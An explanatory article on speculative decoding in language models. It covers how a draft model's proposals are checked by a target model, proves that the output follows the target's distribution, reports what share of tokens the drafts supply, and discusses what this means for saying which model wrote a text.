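# Speculative decoding and which model produces a language model's tokens

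## How two models come to write one text

Speculative decoding makes large language models write faster. A smaller, faster model proposes the next few words of a text, and the large model checks all the proposals in a single run. With the standard checking rule, the finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as text the large model would have written alone, even though most of its words may have started as the small model's proposals. This raises, in an unusually clear form, the old question of who wrote a text when one party suggests the words and another approves them. It also raises a newer question about which part of the system people mean when they talk about "the AI" that answered them.

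### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. In *Looking back at speculative decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) give the example of "One small step for man, one giant leap for mankind", which a common tokenizer splits into 12 tokens.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In another example from the same article, a model might give "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30% after "The most well known movie director is". The sampler, a separate piece of ordinary code, then picks a token. It can use a random number, so that "Steven" comes out about seven times in ten, or it can always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities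 for the next one. So even when only one model is involved, the phrase "the model wrote this word" covers two steps, computing the probabilities and picking a token.

A forward pass is one run of the model, from text to probabilities. In each pass, the hardware multiplies long lists of numbers by the model's weights, the billions of values fixed by training. The KV cache stores some internal vectors (keys and values) for each earlier token, so later passes do not have to process the whole text again. But generating 12 tokens still takes 12 forward passes in sequence, because each pass needs the token from the previous one.

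This is slow for a slightly surprising reason. The arithmetic is not the problem. Before the hardware can multiply by the weights it has to fetch them from memory, and it has to do so again for every token; for a large model, Leviathan and colleagues put the traffic at around a terabyte per word. Modern chips can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A language model writing a reply needs only a few operations per byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while the weights arrive. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, a paper from the chip company Exstill, measured how large the gap can get. An Nvidia B300 running a small model for one user took 2.15 milliseconds per token. A chip that drew the same power and spent all of it on the arithmetic would, they calculate, need 1.9 microseconds.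 (Part of that gap comes from layers of software and not from memory.)

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The hardware cannot compute the probabilities for the fifth token of a reply until it has the fourth. But given four candidate tokens in advance, it can score all the positions in one pass, because it already has the input for each. It fetches the weights once and uses them for every position. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, observed that scoring a short run of tokens this way takes about as long as generating a single token.

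The saving depends on idle capacity, and a server that handles many conversations in the same pass has less of it. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) tried the method on a laptop, and three of five set-ups ran slower than the large model alone. In some, the small model was too slow to produce a saving, and in others the software scored the positions one at a time instead of in parallel.

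### One round, step by step

The large model, whose probabilities the text is supposed to follow, is the target model. The small one is the draft model. Let p stand for the target's probabilities and q for the draft's, which is the lettering that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use. (Chen and colleagues have the two letters the other way round.)

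Suppose the text so far is "The keeper climbed the" and the system drafts five tokens at a time. The draft model first runs five times, quickly, and after each run the sampler picks a token from the model's distribution, q. The five drafted tokens are "stairs to the top of".

Then, in the verification pass, the target model runs once over all five tokens. It produces six sets of probabilities, one for the token after "The keeper climbed the", one for the token after "The keeper climbed the stairs", and so on up to the token that would follow "of".

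The sampler checks the proposed tokens from left to right. For each one, it compares p with q, draws a random number, and keeps or rejects the token. Suppose it keeps "stairs" and "to" but rejects "the". It then draws one replacement from the target's probabilities, adjusted to account for the draft's, and gets "light".

| Drafted token | What happens to it | What the text gains |
|---|---|---|
| stairs | kept | stairs |
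| to | kept | to |
| the | rejected | light (a new draw) |
| top | discarded | nothing |
| of | discarded | nothing |

The algorithm discards "top" and "of" regardless of their scores, because the target scored them as continuations of "climbed the stairs to the", which is no longer in the text. The text now reads "The keeper climbed the stairs to light", and the next round starts from there.

One pass of the target has produced three tokens instead of the usual one. If the sampler had rejected the first drafted token, "stairs", the round would still have produced its replacement, so the target never needs more passes than it would have needed alone. If the sampler had accepted all five drafted tokens, it could have drawn a sixth from the last set of probabilities without another pass of the target.

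At the end of the round, both models in Chordiya's implementation cut their KV caches back to the accepted length. This removes the vectors for "the top of", so no later pass can use them. The target's vectors for "stairs" and "to" are ones it computed itself during the verification pass, not copies of the draft's.

Leviathan and colleagues give an example in their 2023 paper, a 38-token sentence about Japan's Nikkei index. A target model with 97 million parameters and a draft model with 6 million produced it in nine passes of the target. Each pass adds one token that is not an accepted proposal, so about 29 of the 38 tokens were first proposed by the draft model.

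### Where the method comes from

Processor designers had the underlying idea first. In speculative execution, a processor does work before it is clear whether the program needs the result, and discards the result if it doesn't. The best-known form is branch prediction, in which the processor reaches a branch in the program and continues along the more likely path before the correct one has been determined.

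Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018) brought the same pattern to text in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*. They added output layers to a translation model so that it predicted several upcoming tokens at once, then had the original model score the predictions and kept only those before the first mismatch. In their example, the predictions are "in", "the" and "bus", but the original model scores "car" highest for the third position, so only "in the" is kept. The procedure provably gives the same output as greedy decoding, and in their experiments it cut the number of iterations by up to half with no loss of quality.

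It could not handle sampling, where tokens are chosen at random and there is no single correct token to match. In their 2024 article, Leviathan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models that each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random. A system that requires an exact match will accept the fast model's pick one time in a hundred, even though the fast and slow models are identical.

According to *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference*, a 2024 survey by Xia, Yang and colleagues, SpecDec then introduced a separate draft model, with a looser check. Two teams developed the rule that handles sampling exactly. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google first published it in 2022. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind write that they worked "concurrently and independently" and that the core idea is the same. Both teams could use an ordinary small language model as the draft. Leviathan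 and colleagues made T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, two to three times faster. Chen and colleagues sped up the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla by a factor of 2 to 2.5, using a 4-billion-parameter draft model that took 1.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 14.1 for Chinchilla.

### How common it is now

As of 2026, large providers generate a good share of the text they serve with some version of speculative decoding. Google researchers reported in 2024 that it speeds up AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search. In *A New Era of Discovery*, Matias (2026) credits newer techniques built on it with the current speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

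DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has published more detail. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new drafting system that ran on live user traffic in the DeepSeek-V4 service. It made generation 60% to 85% faster for each user of the smaller V4 model, at the same total output. The older system it was compared with was also a drafter, which proposed one token per round, so DeepSeek's users were already reading speculatively decoded text before the upgrade. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds that the same drafting module speeds up the practice answers that the model generates during its own training.

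Open models now routinely ship with drafters. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a drafting head inside the model's checkpoint and separate drafters released alongside it. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Speculative Decoding Comparisons*, a set of public benchmark pages, lists 64 tests with speculative decoding on and off, across six large open models and many Nvidia and AMD chips.

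How far this extends to closed models outside Google is harder to establish. Manohararajah and Thangarasa call the technique "standard at the frontier" and write that the major closed models all run with a drafter of some kind. That is plausible, but they are describing other firms' systems, and their own company is designing a chip to run drafters. Smaller operators seem to lag. Bowerman (2026), in *How speculative decoding delivers faster LLM inference*, written for the software company Red Hat, still counts it among the "most underutilized optimizations" in production. Red Hat sells a related product, so it too has a reason to see a gap in adoption. Both claims could be true if the largest services have adopted the method and many companies that run their own models have not.

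### Two descriptions of the same tokens

The algorithm in Leviathan and colleagues' paper has a comment near the end: "Return one token from M_p, and n tokens from M_q", where M_p is the target model and M_q is the draft model. By this count, "stairs" and "to" came from the draft model, and only "light" came from the target.

In November 2026 Manohararajah and Thangarasa wrote of the same procedure, "Every token the user sees is still the target's own". By this description, all three words belong to the target.

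The two lines come from a programmer's note and a paper about chips, not from works of philosophy, and both are a little loose. The replacement token does not come from the target's probabilities alone, since the adjustment subtracts the draft's. The chip paper supports its line by saying that the target keeps the proposals that match what it would have written itself, which fits greedy decoding. With sampling, as the paper also notes, the output follows the target's distribution "though not necessarily as the same sequence", so it is much less clear what the target "would have written" at a given spot.

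Even after these repairs the two descriptions pull in different directions. They can still both be right, because they answer different questions.

The programmer's comment is about which process generated a token, and a log of the round would show this. The sampler picked "stairs" from q before the target had computed anything for that position. One could still argue about how much credit the check deserves, since no proposal enters the text without it.

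The chip paper's phrase "the target's own" is closer to a claim about whose words the text is. People often separate this from the question of who produced the words. A speechwriter drafts a speech, the minister strikes out a paragraph and reads the rest aloud, and newspapers report it as what the minister said, which nobody considers a mistake. A verification pass may not have enough in common with what the minister does, since the minister understands the speech and decides to endorse it.

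Neither line bears on which system, if any, is the subject, meaning the thing that has beliefs or experiences. Readers who are sure that no language model has a mind can set this question aside, though they still need answers about generation and ownership. Anyone less sure has to say what the subject would include. It could be the target model alone, the combination of target model, draft model and sampler, or perhaps the running conversation, whatever hardware carries it.

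Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The draft model might generate most of the tokens in a reply and still not be part of the subject, just as a phone's autocomplete is not part of the person typing. It could also be part of the subject even in a round where it contributes nothing to the text because the sampler rejects its first proposal.

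## Why the text follows the large model's distribution exactly

Speculatively decoded text provably has the same probabilities as the target model's own text if the decoder accepts and rejects proposals using a particular rule, which Leviathan and colleagues call speculative sampling. Both the rule and the proof are short.

### The rule

Take a single position in the text. The draft model has computed its probabilities q, the sampler has drawn a token x from them, and the verification pass has supplied the target's probabilities p for the same position. The sampler keeps x with probability

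min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

The sampler always keeps a drafted token x if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model does. If the target model gives x half as much probability as the draft model does, the sampler keeps it half the time.

After a rejection, the sampler draws a replacement from the residual distribution. To get this, it subtracts q from p for every token in the vocabulary, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1:

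residual(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p − q).

In practice the test is a single comparison, which Zeng and Zanette (2026) write in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* as u·q(x) ≤ p(x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If q(x) is 0.5 and u is 0.1, the sampler keeps x as long as the target gives it a probability of at least 0.05. If u is 0.9, the target has to give it at least 0.45. The target's probabilities therefore affect how likely the sampler is to keep a proposal, but the outcome also depends on chance. Since u depends on neither model, a program can draw it before drafting begins, and Zeng and Zanette use the known draws to decide which continuations are worth drafting.

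Here p and q are the probabilities after any sampling settings are applied, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens a distribution and at 1 leaves it unchanged. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, where the target's top token has probability 1 and every other token has 0. The rule then keeps a proposal exactly when it is the target's top token, which is the older matching test from 2018.

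### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens A, B and C. The target's probabilities are p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the draft's are q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Draft's probability q | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of keeping it if proposed | 5/7 | 1 | 1 | |
| Proposed and kept | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
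| Residual distribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Arrives as a replacement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft gives A a probability of 0.7, while the target gives it 0.5. A is the only token to which the draft gives too much probability, so it is the only proposal the sampler ever rejects. The sampler keeps an A with probability 5/7, so it proposes and keeps A with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, and it keeps every B and C. The acceptance rate, the chance that the sampler keeps a proposal, is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

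In the remaining 0.2 of cases, the draft proposed A and the sampler rejected it. Subtracting q from p gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the residual distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the replacement is equally likely to be B or C. This adds 0.1 to the probability of each, and the totals equal p.

The replacements must make up only the shortage of B's and C's, because the accepted proposals already supply all the A's the text should have. Drawing replacements from p itself would add another 0.2 × 0.5 to A's probability, so A would come out 60% of the time instead of 50%.

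### The proof

The same accounting works for any p and q. The probability that the draft proposes x and the sampler keeps it is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over the vocabulary gives the acceptance rate, Σ min(p, q). The chance of a rejection is whatever is left, 1 − Σ min(p, q). Because the target's probabilities add up to 1, this equals Σ max(0, p − q), the number by which the residual distribution was divided. The division therefore cancels, and the probability that x arrives as a replacement is simply max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

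min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The sum is p(x) whichever of the two numbers is smaller. If p(x) is smaller, the sum is p(x) + 0, and if q(x) is smaller, it is q(x) + (p(x) − q(x)).

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The whole text therefore follows the target's distribution if each next token follows the target's distribution given the text so far. Accepted proposals and replacements together meet this condition, by the argument above. The extra token after a fully accepted draft also meets it, because the sampler draws that token directly from the target's probabilities. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* that every possible complete sequence has exactly the probability that the target alone would have given it.

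### What the proof needs from the draft

The proof does not depend on q resembling p. Leviathan and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for any draft model "without restriction".

The output follows p even if the draft ignores the text. Suppose the draft in the three-token example always proposes C, so that q = (0, 0, 1). The sampler keeps C with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8 it rejects C and samples from the residual distribution, (0.625, 0.375, 0). It therefore outputs A with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and B with probability 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, which match p.

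Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Point Mass* that the serving program SGLang also proposes one fixed candidate when it uses one popular type of drafter. It always submits the drafter's top token and, at temperature 1, accepts it with probability p(x), which is the same rule with q(x) set to 1.

A bad draft model wastes time but doesn't change the distribution of the text, even if it chooses tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a draft would propose each token with probability 0.00001. If the target had only about a hundred plausible continuations, the sampler would keep roughly one proposal in a thousand. Leviathan and colleagues mention this case as a theoretical curiosity, since it still guarantees a tiny reduction in the number of target passes.

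The drafter need not be a neural network either. In *Speculative Decoding*, a study of the vLLM serving program, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a drafter that looks for a repeated phrase in the earlier text and proposes whatever followed it last time. On code-editing requests where the output closely repeated the prompt, this lookup gave larger speedups than trained drafters. In such cases, the user wrote many of the proposed passages.

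The implementation must meet some conditions for the match to be exact. The two models must share a vocabulary. Chordiya gives TinyLlama and Llama 3.1 as a tempting pair that fails, because TinyLlama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has 128,256. The sampler must also use the probabilities q from which the draft token was actually drawn, because an incorrect q would make both the acceptance test and the residual wrong.

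A less obvious condition is that the choice of which tokens to check must not depend on the outcome of the draw it applies to. Cheng and colleagues give this warning about DeepSeek's DSpark system, which saves work by checking only the drafted tokens that seem likely to survive. In the three-token example, suppose the system skips the test whenever the drafted token is C and draws from p instead. Even though p is the right distribution, A now comes out 55% of the time, B 33% and C only 12%. DeepSeek's live system avoids the problem by setting the cut-off from confidence scores computed two steps earlier, before the current token exists.

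### Where a visible token probably came from

The proof divides each token's probability into a part from accepted draft proposals and a part from replacements. We can therefore also use it to calculate how likely it is that a token x was the draft's proposal, given that x appears at a position where the sampler tested one.

The probability that the draft proposed x and the sampler kept it is min(p(x), q(x)). The probability that x appears at all is p(x). Dividing the first by the second gives

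P(drafted | x appears) = min(1, q(x)/p(x)).

For A this is 1, for B it is 2/3, and for C it is 1/2.

This is the acceptance formula with p and q exchanged, and the two are easy to confuse. A token's chance of acceptance is a poor guide to whether a copy of it in the finished text began as a proposal. A is the only token the sampler ever rejects, but the residual distribution contains no A's, so every A in the text began as a proposal. Half of the C's in the text are replacements, even though the sampler never rejects a C.

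Averaged over the tokens that appear, the probability that a token came from the draft is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.8, which equals the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is therefore also the share of tokens that came from the draft, counting only positions where the sampler tested a proposal. This excludes the extra token after a fully accepted draft, because there was no proposal for its position.

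Someone with only the text cannot work any of this out, because the formula uses both models' probabilities. The values are also specific to speculative sampling, since other exact rules can produce the same distribution of tokens with different origins.

### Why no similar rule keeps more

Other rules would also reproduce p. Textbook rejection sampling, which Leviathan and colleagues compare with their own method, keeps a proposal with probability p(x)/(M·q(x)), where M is the largest value of p/q over the vocabulary. If the sampler draws from p itself after a rejection, the output still follows p exactly. In the three-token example, M is 2 because the target gives C twice the draft's probability, so the sampler keeps only half of all proposals, compared with 80% under the speculative decoding rule.

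Yin and colleagues considered every procedure that takes one drafted sequence, keeps each token with some probability, and draws from some other distribution after a rejection. They proved that no such procedure that reproduces the large model's distribution p has a lower expected number of rejections than speculative sampling.

For a single token x, the probability that the draft proposes x and the procedure keeps it is at most q(x), because the draft proposes x with probability q(x). It is also at most p(x), or x would appear too often. An exact rule can therefore keep x with probability at most min(p(x), q(x)), and speculative sampling reaches this limit for every token. The minimum rejection rate is the total variation distance between p and q, half the sum of the absolute differences between them. In the example, that is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. Over a whole text, the expected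 number of rejections is the sum of these distances at each step. Yin and colleagues checked the formula on an artificial 50-token process, where it gave 16.41 rejections and the simulated average settled at that figure.

The theorem applies to a single drafted sequence. With several to choose from, a case the same paper explores, a system can reject less often and still be exact. Some systems reject less often by giving up exactness. Engineers chose speculative sampling for speed, but with one draft and an unchanged distribution, it also takes as many tokens from the draft at the tested positions as any accept-or-reject rule can.

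### How many tokens a round produces

Let α be the acceptance rate and γ the number of tokens drafted per round. A round always produces one token. It produces a second if the sampler accepts the first proposal, which has probability α, a third if it accepts the first two, with probability α², and so on. If α is the same at every position and the outcomes are independent, the expected number of tokens is

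1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this comes to about 3.69 tokens per pass of the target. One of them is always a replacement or an extra token, so the other 2.69 are accepted proposals, which make up 73% of the text. This share is a little below 80% because the extra tokens count in the total.

The speedup is smaller than 3.69 because drafting takes time. Leviathan and colleagues calculate it by dividing the expected number of tokens by γc + 1, where c is the time of one draft run as a fraction of the time of one target run. The calculation assumes spare arithmetic capacity, because the target does about 1.63 times as much arithmetic in this example as it would alone, not counting the draft's own arithmetic.

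In practice, acceptance rates vary with position. Liu and colleagues measured 92%, 68% and 38% at the first, second and third drafted positions for GLM-4.5-Air. That model's public release includes a single drafting module, which was trained mainly to predict the first of those tokens and is reused for the others. Chordiya points out that the formula is an upper bound when acceptance falls like this. But acceptance can also rise with position. Cheng and colleagues tested Eagle3, a drafter that takes its own earlier proposals into account, on chat prompts. Among cases where the sampler had accepted every earlier drafted token, acceptance rose from 53% at the first position to 74% deeper into the draft.

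Published acceptance rates therefore need careful interpretation. Some papers count only proposals that the sampler reached, as Cheng and colleagues did in that measurement. Others divide accepted tokens by all drafted tokens, including those discarded after an earlier rejection. Chordiya's rate is calculated the second way, and it drops from 69.7% with one drafted token per round to 37.8% with six, partly because longer drafts contain more tokens that the sampler never reaches.

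### The first measurements

Leviathan and colleagues' best draft model for T5-XXL was T5-small, which has 77 million parameters. On English-to-German translation, the acceptance rate α was 0.75 with greedy decoding and 0.62 with ordinary sampling, and the system ran 3.4 and 2.6 times as fast as T5-XXL alone. On news summarisation, α was 0.65 and 0.53, with speedups of 3.1 and 2.3. By the formula above, T5-small would have produced roughly 60% to 70% of the translated tokens, though it is less than a hundredth the size of T5-XXL.

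A larger draft agreed with the target more often but was slower overall. With an 800-million-parameter draft, greedy translation had an α of 0.82 but a speedup of only 1.7. A bigram table, which predicts each token only from the one before it, had an acceptance rate of about 0.2 on translation, enough to make T5-XXL an estimated 1.25 times as fast.

Chen and colleagues drafted four tokens at a time for Chinchilla. Generation was 1.92 times as fast on XSum, a summarisation test, with ordinary sampling, and 2.46 times as fast on the programming test HumanEval. They also compared the quality of the output:

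| Test | Chinchilla alone | With the draft model |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, sampled (overlap with reference summaries) | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| XSum, greedy | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| HumanEval | 45.1% | 47.0% |

The two HumanEval scores appear to differ by only three problems, with 74 and 77 solved out of 164. Equal scores are also fairly weak evidence of equal distributions, since two quite different models can do equally well on a test. The comparison mainly shows that the program contained no gross error.

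Chordiya made a more direct check, comparing how often each token appeared in about 9,200 tokens generated with speculative decoding and about as many generated without it. The difference was well within what chance would produce; if the two distributions were the same, a difference at least that large would turn up about 98% of the time. This too is a test of the software, since the mathematics was never in doubt. (The mathematics assumes exact arithmetic, and real chips round their results.)

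### How much of today's text is drafted

Recent papers usually report acceptance length, the average number of tokens produced per pass of the target. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, defines it to include the one token per pass that is not an accepted proposal. At an acceptance length of L, therefore, (L − 1)/L of the tokens came from the draft, which is half of them when L is 2.

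Abramovich et al. ran 880 varied prompts with three drafted tokens per round. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports measurements from a running service whose built-in drafter proposes two tokens at a time. Cheng et al. and Wu et al. tested longer drafts on smaller target models, and Zeng and Zanette ran one of the newest large open models, Nemotron 3.5 120B. The shares in the last column are converted from the published lengths.

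| Source | Target and conditions | Acceptance length | Drafted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovich and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B with a 1B draft, greedy | 2.44 | 59% |
| Abramovich and colleagues | Same pair, temperature 1 | 1.98 | 49% |
| Abramovich and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, built-in drafter, greedy | 2.55 | 61% |
| *Beneath the Tokens* | Built-in two-token drafter, three workloads | 2.37–2.60 | 58–61% |
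| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, six benchmarks, temperature 1 | 4.28 | 77% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, temperature 1 | 6.17 | 84% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, difficult chat prompts, temperature 1 | 3.21 | 69% |
| Zeng and Zanette | Nemotron 3.5 120B, temperature 1 | 4.81–5.55 | 79–82% |

The Nemotron figures come from a system that checks a branching tree of drafts with a different rule that is also exact. The conversion assumes that the extra token is included in these figures, as is usual.

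In most of these tests, the draft supplied more than half of the text, and sometimes more than four fifths. Some of the variation comes from the systems' design. A system that drafts three tokens per round can produce at most four per pass, so its drafted share cannot exceed 75%, however good the draft is.

Much of the rest depends on how predictable the text is. In the Nvidia benchmark, the built-in drafter of Qwen3-Next reached an acceptance length of 3.34 on coding and 2.09 on roleplay, or drafted shares of 70% and 52%. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared six drafters retrained on the same data and found that accepted stretches tended to occur where the target's distribution was concentrated on few tokens. Broad labels such as "code" are a poor guide to predictability, since the most and least predictable of their ten benchmarks were both programming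 tests.

Researchers disagree about whether acceptance falls as outputs get longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that on a set of mathematics problems the acceptance length fell from 3.7 in the first 10,000 tokens to 1.5 in the last 10,000, which would mean that the drafted share of tokens fell from 73% to 33%. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) disputes that this happens in general. The drafters that declined had been trained on much shorter texts than they later had to continue, and an independent small model has no such mismatch with its target. Liu and colleagues saw acceptance rise during long scientific answers, including with a trained drafter. The decline looks more like a fault of particular drafters than a property of long texts.

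The number of other users can matter too. In Liu and colleagues' tests with one trained drafter, the speedup fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the number of requests handled together rose from 1 to 128. DeepSeek's system checks fewer drafted tokens per request when traffic is heavy. A reply written at a busy hour will therefore tend to contain fewer drafted tokens than a reply to the same prompt at a quiet hour, although both follow the same distribution.

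## What equal distributions leave open about a single token

Leviathan and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2023 paper that their method makes T5-XXL faster "with identical outputs". This is true with greedy decoding, but with sampling, their proof shows only that each possible output has the same probability as it would if the target model ran alone. It doesn't show whether the target model, running alone, would have produced the particular token in the text.

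Suppose the target model gave "stairs" a probability of 40% and "ladder" 30% after "The keeper climbed the". Running alone, it might have produced either word. To know which, we would need the result of a random draw that never took place.

### Two runs with the same probabilities

A coupling is a way of running two random processes jointly that fixes how often their outcomes agree without changing either one's distribution. For example, if we toss two fair coins separately, they agree half the time. If we glue them together with both heads facing up, they always agree, and if we glue one upside down, they never do. Each coin still lands heads half the time, so someone who watches only one coin cannot tell which arrangement we chose.

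The same holds for an assisted run, which uses the draft model, and a solo run of the target. In the example with the tokens A, B and C, both runs follow p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If their random numbers are independent, the runs produce the same token with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Linking the random numbers can make the runs always agree or always disagree. They always disagree if, for example, the solo run produces B or C whenever the assisted run produces A, and produces A otherwise. Each run can still produce A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time.

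The proof of equal distributions is compatible with all of these arrangements, so we cannot use it to work out how often the solo run would have given the same word.

The two runs can differ most often where the target spreads its probability over several tokens. But if it gives one token a probability of 0.9, each run misses that token 10% of the time, so the runs must agree at least 80% of the time, however we link their random choices. With greedy decoding, they always agree.

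### Four exact rules

In practice, the link between the runs depends on how the program uses its random numbers. At least four checking rules reproduce the target's distribution exactly, and they link the draft to the text in different ways.

Greedy matching, the rule from 2018, always outputs the target model's top token, whatever the draft model proposes. In the example, that token is A.

Draw-and-match extends this to sampling. The draft proposes a token from q. The sampler then uses a separate random number to draw a token from p, and puts that token into the text. If the two tokens match, the proposal counts as accepted and the system can go on to the next drafted position. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) explains speculative decoding this way before turning to more efficient versions. The acceptance rate in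 the example is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.43. The rule rejects many good proposals, and even a draft identical to the target would have an acceptance rate of only 0.38.

Speculative sampling avoids most of that waste and accepts 80% of proposals by reusing the draft's random draw. When the sampler keeps a drafted token, the draw from q and the acceptance test replace a draw from p, so no token is ever drawn from p at that position.

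The fourth rule uses shared noise. For each token in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and divides −ln(u) by the token's probability. It then chooses the token with the smallest result. This method chooses each token exactly as often as its probability requires, so a model that uses it samples correctly from its own distribution. Engineers call it Gumbel sampling, after the distribution that the noise follows when the calculation uses logarithms.

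With shared noise, the draft's race and the target's race use the same distances. Suppose the distances for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9. At the target's speeds, the times are 2.0, 1.67 and 4.5, so B wins. At the draft's speeds, they are 1.43, 2.5 and 9.0, so A wins. The draft's proposal, A, does not match the target's choice, and B goes into the text. More often the two races have the same winner, because a token with a short distance has an advantage in both. The formula that Daliri and colleagues derive for the matching probability gives 0.79 in the example.

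| Rule | What fixes the token in the text | Acceptance rate in the example | Can another draft change the token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy matching | The target's top token | 1 if the draft is also greedy | No |
| Draw-and-match | p and the target's own random number | 0.43 | No |
| Speculative sampling | p, q and all the random numbers | 0.80 | Yes |
| Shared noise | p and the shared noise | 0.79 | No |

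If these rates held at every position and the system drafted five tokens at a time, draw-and-match would produce 1.74 tokens per pass of the target, shared noise 3.63 and speculative sampling 3.69.

The small gap between the last two figures is partly due to luck. Daliri and colleagues describe the general problem using two people, Alice and Bob, who each draw from their own distribution and want to draw the same item. In speculative sampling, Alice (the draft) tells Bob her item and her whole distribution before he chooses. With shared noise, they have only the random numbers in common, which can make them agree much less often. Suppose three people hold the distributions (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), and each names an item without hearing from the others. All three can't name the same item, because each item is impossible for one of them. So at most one pair can agree at a time, and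 some pair must agree no more than a third of the time. With communication, any pair could agree half the time.

On real text, Gumbel sampling seems to lower the matching rate only modestly. Daliri and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models at 32 positions in each of several answers, repeating each pair of draws 20,000 times. Gumbel sampling often came close to the highest matching rate that any method could achieve.

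### Changing the draft and keeping the random numbers

As an example for the last column of the table, suppose the program picks a drafted token by laying the draft model's probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and taking the token whose segment contains a random number. That number is 0.5, and the random number for the acceptance test is 0.3.

With the original draft, q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), A covers the interval from 0 to 0.7, so the draft proposes A. The sampler keeps A with probability 5/7, about 0.71, and since 0.3 is below that, A goes into the text.

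With a different draft model, whose probabilities are q′ = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), A covers only 0 to 0.1 and B covers 0.1 to 0.8, so the same random number makes the draft propose B. The sampler keeps B with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The acceptance number is still 0.3, which is below 0.43, so B goes into the text. The word has changed even though the target's probabilities and the random numbers are the same.

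Exchanging q for q′ often changes the token. Over all possible values of the random numbers, it does so 61% of the time, while two independent draws from p would differ 62% of the time. The two drafts here assign very different probabilities, and an updated version of the same draft would change fewer tokens. The draft also affects the tokens that replace its rejected proposals, which are always B or C with q and always A with q′.

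Daliri and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems, a class of very difficult computing problems, can be approximated efficiently. With the random seed fixed and no draft model, it answered, "Yes some NP-hard problems have efficient approximation algorithms." With a 9-billion-parameter draft model and the standard rule, it answered, "Yes often within a bounded factor of the optimal solution." A 2-billion-parameter draft model led to a third wording. With shared noise, the answer with either draft model matched the answer without one word for word.

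In the run with the larger draft, the text first differed from the solo run's at the second word, where the sampler accepted the proposal "often" and the solo run had "some". After that, the target was continuing a different sentence, so small effects on single tokens add up quickly. If a new draft changed only one token in a hundred, a 500-token reply would be unchanged less than 1% of the time.

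Under the other three rules, changing the draft cannot do this as long as the program ties its random numbers to positions in the text. If it took the next number from a list instead, discarded proposals would use up some of the numbers, and all later positions would get different ones.

Even without a draft model, what the target model would have written is not fully determined either, because rounding on real hardware depends on the order of the arithmetic, which varies with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from Thinking Machines Lab in which the Qwen-3-235B model processed one input 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different outputs.

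### Swapping the draft and removing it

Swapping one draft for another is a well-defined change once we know the program, but removing the draft is less clear. With draw-and-match or shared noise, the solo run can reuse the noise that produced the target's token in the assisted run, and it produces the same text. With speculative sampling, there is no obvious choice of noise for the solo run. The assisted run uses up to three random numbers at a position, one to draft, one to test and one to replace, while a solo run needs only one if it divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens according to p.

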